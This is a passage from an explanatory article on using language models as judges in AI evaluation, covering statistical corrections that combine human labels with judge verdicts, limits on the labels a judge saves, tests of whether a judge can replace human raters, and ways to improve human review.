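where N is the 5,000 pairs and n is the 200. Count a win for the model as 1 and a loss as 0. On each pair, the difference between the judge and the person is then 0 if they agree and 1 or −1 if they don't. If they agree on 75% of pairs, the variance of that difference is 0.25 − 0.09², or 0.242. The variance of people's votes is 0.52 × 0.48, or 0.250, nearly the same. The judge's error is almost as hard to estimate as the win rate itself, so the basic method saves nothing. At 90% agreement the variance of the difference falls to 0.092 and the judge becomes useful:

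| Method | 95% interval | 200 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| People's votes alone | ±6.9 points | 200 |
| Basic correction, 75% agreement | ±7.0 points | about 198 |
| Basic correction, 90% agreement | ±4.4 points | about 490 |

A tuned version, often called PPI++, adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge. It averages the corrected rate and the rate from people's votes alone, giving the corrected rate more weight when the judge's verdicts match people's more closely. At 75% agreement, it would give each about half the weight, for an estimate of 51.5%, and the 200 labels would give an estimate as precise as about 265 labels would without the judge. At 90% agreement, that figure would be about 540. With the best weight, the tuned estimate is never less precise than people's votes alone, though in practice the evaluator has to estimate that weight from the data.

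### Why a judge saves fewer labels than one might hope

More verdicts from the judge cannot make up for too few from people. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that however many verdicts the judge gives, each human label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the judge. Their best-known result follows from this limit. If the judge is right about a model's answers no more often than the model itself is right, and at least half the time, then ρ² is at most 0.5. Human labels are then worth at most double, so the judge can at best halve the number needed.

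Human review is still needed because the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model does. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge is also wrong on 100. In a good case, the judge catches all 100 of the model's mistakes but also marks 100 correct answers as wrong. Half of the answers it marks wrong are therefore correct, and each human label combined with the judge's verdicts is as informative as 1.8 human labels alone. If the judge misses some of the model's mistakes, the gain is smaller.

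The theorem assumes that every answer has a true yes-or-no score, that evaluators choose items at random, and that the correction is unbiased and uses only the scores, not the content of the prompts. It is most relevant where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If judging is easier, the judge may make fewer mistakes than the model, which raises the limit. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model raises it from twice as many labels to four times as many. Sampling different kinds of prompt separately may also help, though in the paper's tests with the strongest models it rarely more than doubled the value of a label.

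In practice, using a model as a judge usually reduced the number of labels needed by less than the theorem allows. On MMLU, the number fell by more than half only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-bench, where experts' preferences served as the ground truth, using GPT-4 as the judge reduced it by just under half at most across the six models.

### From correctness to preference

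The formula also applies to preference if the "true" score is whether a person chose the model's reply. The factor-of-two limit is harder to apply, because it then requires that the judge agree with people no more often than the model wins. That is plausible for a model that wins 90% of its comparisons. But when two models are closely matched, each wins about half the time, and almost any useful judge agrees with people more often than that.

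The limit based on correlation still holds, however. If people and the judge each choose a model half the time, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so the most that 100 human labels can be worth is:

| Agreement with people | Correlation ρ | Maximum worth of 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.32 | 111 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 133 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 196 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 526 |

A judge therefore has to agree with people about 85% of the time to halve the number of human labels needed for a close contest. On many open-ended tasks that is impossible, because people don't agree with one another enough. If two experts agree on 71% of pairs and there are no ties, even a judge that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single expert at most 82% of the time. With that judge, 100 human labels would be worth at most about 170. For tasks like those in GDPval, paying for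 experts' time is likely to remain the main cost of a precise comparison, however good judge models become.

### When a judge may replace a person

An evaluator may want to know whether a judge is good enough to do a human rater's job. A fixed pass mark for accuracy is a poor guide, because on a difficult task even a good human rater would miss it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge with each human rater instead:

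1. At least three people rate the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items.
2. The evaluator leaves out one person and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person is closer to the others.
3. The evaluator calculates how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge.
4. The judge beats that person if its rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance for the cost of human work.
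5. The evaluator repeats this for everyone, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three editors have each chosen the better of two cover letters in 100 pairs. On 80 pairs, the judge agrees with the other two editors at least as well as the first editor does. On 85, the first editor agrees with them at least as well as the judge does. (Ties count for both, so the figures add up to more than 100.) With an allowance of 20 points, the judge's 80% has to be significantly above 65%, which is 85% minus the allowance, and it is. With an allowance of 10 points, it has to be significantly above 75%, and 100 pairs are too few to establish that.

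The result can depend on how far an AI judge is allowed to fall behind the people it would replace. Calderon and colleagues allow 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled raters and 10 for crowd workers, because replacing more expensive people saves more money. But this lets a judge fall furthest behind the people whose opinions are most valuable, and an evaluator of medical advice might reasonably allow much less.

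In the main test, none of the six models passed on MT-bench, the dataset behind much of the early confidence in judge models. The three MT-bench experts rated only about 82 pairs each on average and often disagreed, which makes the test hard to pass. Almost all the models passed on four of the other nine datasets.

Those models are now old, but replacing human raters with a model still often fails. In November 2026, Omar and colleagues published a successor test that works when different people have rated different items. It replaces one of three human verdicts on each item with the judge's and checks whether agreement among the three falls. By default, the judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations. Using the best of several prompts for each judge raised that to 95, though some of the increase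 may be luck from having several tries.

Passing this test justifies replacing one of three human raters, not all three. If three models share habits, their verdicts provide less independent evidence than three people's. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and found that AI-written reviews resembled one another more than the other reviews did. The difference was small, with an average similarity of 0.486 against 0.467, and similar wording doesn't prove similar judgement. But the models' errors in rubric grading also overlapped heavily, which is stronger evidence that their verdicts are less independent.

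### The case against human reviewers

Expert review is slow and expensive. GDPval's experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a piece of work the first time they saw its task, compared with 404 minutes for a professional to do the task. GPT-5 produced the work 90 times faster than a person, but Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that when an expert had to review it and redo the failures, the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast as leaving the task to a professional. The study used nine comparisons per task for each model. For 220 tasks, that is nearly 2,000 comparisons per model and at least as many hours of expert time.

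Human reviewers are also inconsistent. When maintainers reviewed human-written patches their own projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. Reviewers also miss errors in well-written text. People rated inaccurate medical answers about as trustworthy as doctors' advice. On some work, reviewers now know less than the model. If a model writes a better treatment plan than the reviewing doctor would, the doctor may mark down the parts that are unfamiliar but right.

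Dorner and colleagues' theorem supports part of this objection, because it applies to any cheap evaluator, human or not. If crowd workers are right less often than the model they grade, their labels add little to labels from people who know the answer. Replacing a judge model with poorly qualified reviewers would therefore cost more and leave the same limit in place.

Beliefs about a text can mislead reviewers, as can the text itself. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested this by having people and 13 language models compare versions of literary passages. Some saw the correct authors' names, while others saw the names swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared to be human work and vice versa. The passages were the same in both conditions, so the writing could not explain a preference that changed with the names. The paper describes a bias in favour of supposedly human work in both people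 and models. Hiding the names would have removed this bias, but replacing the people with models would not.

### Making human review better

The best answer to these objections is to improve human review. Experts make fewer factual mistakes than casual voters, but they are hard to keep available. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions for European executives, concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess open-ended work. It also acknowledges that a different group of experts would give different numbers, and that adding new models gets harder as the original experts move on. It tested only one model as an automatic judge, so it can't show that every automatic judge would do worse.

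More time and better tools help because reviewers don't need to know everything in advance. A reviewer who has an hour and access to the housing rules can find out that a letter gives the wrong notice period. A programmer can run a patch on a case the tests don't cover.

Models can also help reviewers by pointing out possible faults and where to find the evidence. A reviewer who could not have found an error alone may still be able to confirm it. If a model flags a contradiction between a summary and page 40 of a report, the reviewer can read page 40. This works less well for a claim such as "the argument is weak", which the reviewer has to judge from scratch.

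Human reviewers may defer too much to model graders. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, software engineers and model graders judged coding agents' attempts against a rubric. Each model grader agreed with the main engineer on 85% to 86% of the criteria, compared with 85% for a second engineer. But the models' results varied more when they had to pick the better of two attempts. Gemini 4 Argon and the second engineer each matched the main engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, while Claude Fable 5.1 matched on 13 and GPT-6 Astra on 9.

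But when the model graders were unanimous, both engineers saw their verdict before giving their own. Suppose an engineer working alone would agree with the graders on 80% of criteria, but switches to the graders' verdict on half of the rest after seeing it. Recorded agreement would be 90%, even though the graders were no better. The engineers' agreement with each other may also be too high, because both saw the same verdicts. Reviewers could avoid this by recording their own verdict first, then reading the model's objections and noting what changed their mind. This would give the evaluator a fair measure of agreement and a record of the errors the reviewers had missed.

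Later outcomes can also be used to check reviewers' judgments. Developers can see whether they had to undo a change, and doctors can see whether a patient came back with the same complaint. These outcomes can reveal mistakes that more opinions from the same reviewers might never reveal. But they take time to appear, and they can have other causes, since a patient may recover despite bad advice. Random assignment can account for those causes when there are enough cases. A tenant who sends a single letter to a landlord will learn whether the rent came down, but not whether the other draft would have worked better.
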